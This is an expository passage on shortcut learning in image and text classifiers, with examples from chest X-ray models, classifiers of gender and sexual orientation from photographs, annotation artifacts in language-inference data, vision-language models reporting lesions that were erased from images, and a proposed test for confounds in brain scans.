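A second network, developed by Gale and colleagues, passed a similar test. Its AUC was 0.99 both on randomly chosen people and after matching. The test was less strict because there were fewer recorded variables to match on, but a network that relied mainly on those variables could not have done so well.

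The two networks show that a shortcut in one classifier isn't evidence of a shortcut in another, even when both do the same task. They also support matching as a test, since it reduced one network's accuracy to chance and left the other's unchanged, despite Snoek and colleagues' warning that matching inflates accuracy.

### Adding a disease to an X-ray

Editing an image can test for a shortcut directly, without the record of every confound that matching needs. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a program that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. Two radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic. For the six conditions used in the main tests, the requested disease appeared in 89% to 99% of images.

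The researchers took X-rays showing no disease, added one condition at a time, and measured how much each model's predictions changed for the other conditions. Every model raised some of those predictions. In Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised predictions for other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points. In ElixrB, adding other conditions raised predictions of pneumonia or fluid in the lungs by 58 to 75 points. These models may partly detect whether a patient looks generally ill, because diseases often occur together in the training data.

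Some of the higher predictions for an enlarged heart may have been correct, because the program often enlarged the heart when adding another condition. It did so in 35% to 50% of images for most conditions and in 92% for fluid in the lungs. But the enlarged hearts can't explain why adding fluid to the lungs raised predictions of a hernia.

Cooke and colleagues then trained a network on real and edited X-rays together. Its AUC for detecting fluid in the lungs was 0.90 on NIH data, compared with 0.77 for a network trained only on real X-rays, but the gain on a Spanish dataset was smaller, from 0.76 to 0.80. Most of the false increases disappeared. However, each edited image contained only one added disease, and the network tended to underestimate other conditions when one was present, partly replacing the original shortcut with its opposite.

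### Faces on dating websites

Badgeley and colleagues mention a system that predicted gender from photographs of the eye partly by detecting mascara. Women wear mascara more often than men, so the system could predict correctly even if their eyes were anatomically the same.

A more contested case concerns sexual orientation. In *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images* (2018), Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used 35,326 photographs from a dating website. Given one photograph each of a gay man and a heterosexual man, their classifier picked the gay man 81% of the time. It was right 71% of the time for women. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. With five photographs of each person, the classifier reached 91% for men and 83% for women.

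Wang and Kosinski acknowledged that the classifier used grooming as well as fixed features such as nose shape. But they argued that gay men and women tended to have faces less typical of their sex, and that this fitted a theory attributing sexual orientation to prenatal hormones. They went from the classifier's accuracy to a claim about facial anatomy, and then to a biological cause. Going from a sex classifier's accuracy to a claim about brain function, and then to "hardwired" differences, involves similar leaps.

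Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell replied in *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* (2018). They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight respondents differed in make-up, glasses, facial hair and selfie angle. A camera held low makes the jaw look larger. Using only the answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a woman wears eyeshadow, they could pick out the lesbian from a pair of women about 70% of the time, almost as often as the classifier did.

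Like the confound baselines for brain scans, this shows that presentation could explain the classifier's accuracy for women, but not that it does. John Leuner tested the explanation in *A Replication Study* (2019), with 20,910 new photographs from dating websites. His network scored 68% for men and 77% for women. Its predictions held up when he changed a person's make-up, glasses, facial hair or head angle, which is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' explanation.

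But Leuner also trained a model on photographs so blurred that little more than colour and brightness remained, and it scored 63% for men and 72% for women. Most of the network's advantage over guessing therefore didn't require detailed facial anatomy. The replication confirmed that dating photographs contain information about sexual orientation, but didn't establish how much of it comes from the shape of the face.

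A replication on similar photographs can't settle that question, just as repeating a sex classification in another brain-scan dataset can't rule out head size as the explanation. Brain scans have the advantage of being more standardised than dating photographs, which people choose to attract a partner. Volunteers in a scanner lie in the same position and follow the same instructions, which removes differences in presentation, but they still differ in how they breathe and how large their heads are.

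### Answering without the evidence

In text, researchers can test for shortcuts by withholding information the task requires. One standard task gives a model two sentences and asks whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar outdoors" implies "A man is making music". Nobody can do the task properly from the second sentence alone.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It was right about 67% of the time on one widely used dataset and 53% on another, compared with about a third for guessing on either. The workers who wrote the sentences had left clues in their wording. For instance, they often used words such as "nobody" and "no" when they needed a contradiction.

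Models given both sentences also did much worse on the examples that the one-sentence classifier got wrong. This suggests that they used the same clues, although those examples may have been harder. The clues came from the way people had built the dataset, not from a scanner or bodily difference.

Recent medical benchmarks have a similar weakness, in that models can answer many of the questions without seeing the image. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues in which most models scored well above chance without the image, even on questions chosen because they need one. In a 2026 study of chest X-rays by Lotfinia and colleagues, a language model that received only the questions scored 55.3%, more than two systems that also received the X-rays. *Artificial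 stupidity or logimorphism?* (Fraser, 2026) cites another study in which leading models described medical images they had not been given, at rates from 0% to 100%.

Gurram and colleagues ran a more precise test on nine commercial models. They used software to erase a lesion, such as a tumour or polyp, from an image and asked each model whether the lesion was present. Since the edit might affect the answer, they also made a control image by filling in an area of the same shape elsewhere and leaving the lesion intact. A model that uses the lesion should answer "no" to the first image and "yes" to the second.

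The models answered correctly for 83% to 89% of the original images with lesions. But after the lesion was erased, they still reported it in 41% to 62% of cases. None of them reported a lesion in a plain grey image, so they weren't answering from the question alone. Something else in the image must have prompted the answer, perhaps the surrounding tissue or a remnant of the lesion. Remnants don't seem to be the main reason, because specialists accepted 20 of the 36 erasures they assessed, and the models still reported a lesion in 43% of those.

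The researchers trained their own model on edited images, and it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions. But it did no better than its untrained version on 103 pairs of unedited images, each pair showing the same patient's colon with and without a polyp. A model can therefore pass a test built from edited images without improving much on real ones. A later version, trained on both edited and unedited images, did much better on real pairs from another hospital.

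### Where brain scans differ

The strongest parallel between X-rays and brain scans is statistical. What a site can predict is calculated the same way for both, so five datasets like Zech's, built from brain scans, would probably give a similar pattern.

The remedies are harder to carry over to brain scans. A person can see a drain or a side marker and crop it out, but breathing affects the whole fMRI signal. This is a difference of degree, because most regions of an X-ray also contain clues to which hospital it came from, and *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examines clues, such as sharpness, that are spread across an entire image.

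X-ray researchers also know what they want a network to detect. A radiologist can point to a collapsed lung, and a laboratory test can confirm COVID-19. No one can locate the female or male organisation of a brain in a scan, so researchers can't erase it and see whether the prediction changes.

Researchers could edit the confound instead. Breathing is easier to edit than a hospital's signature, because belts record it continuously and its average effect on the signal is known. Researchers could take scans without breathing bursts, add the typical effect of a burst, and measure whether a sex classifier's score becomes more male. Adding an artificial burst leaves the person's neural activity unchanged, whereas real scans with and without bursts may also differ in the person's alertness. As with the erased lesions, the test would need a control edit, such as a fluctuation of the same size with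 a different shape over time.
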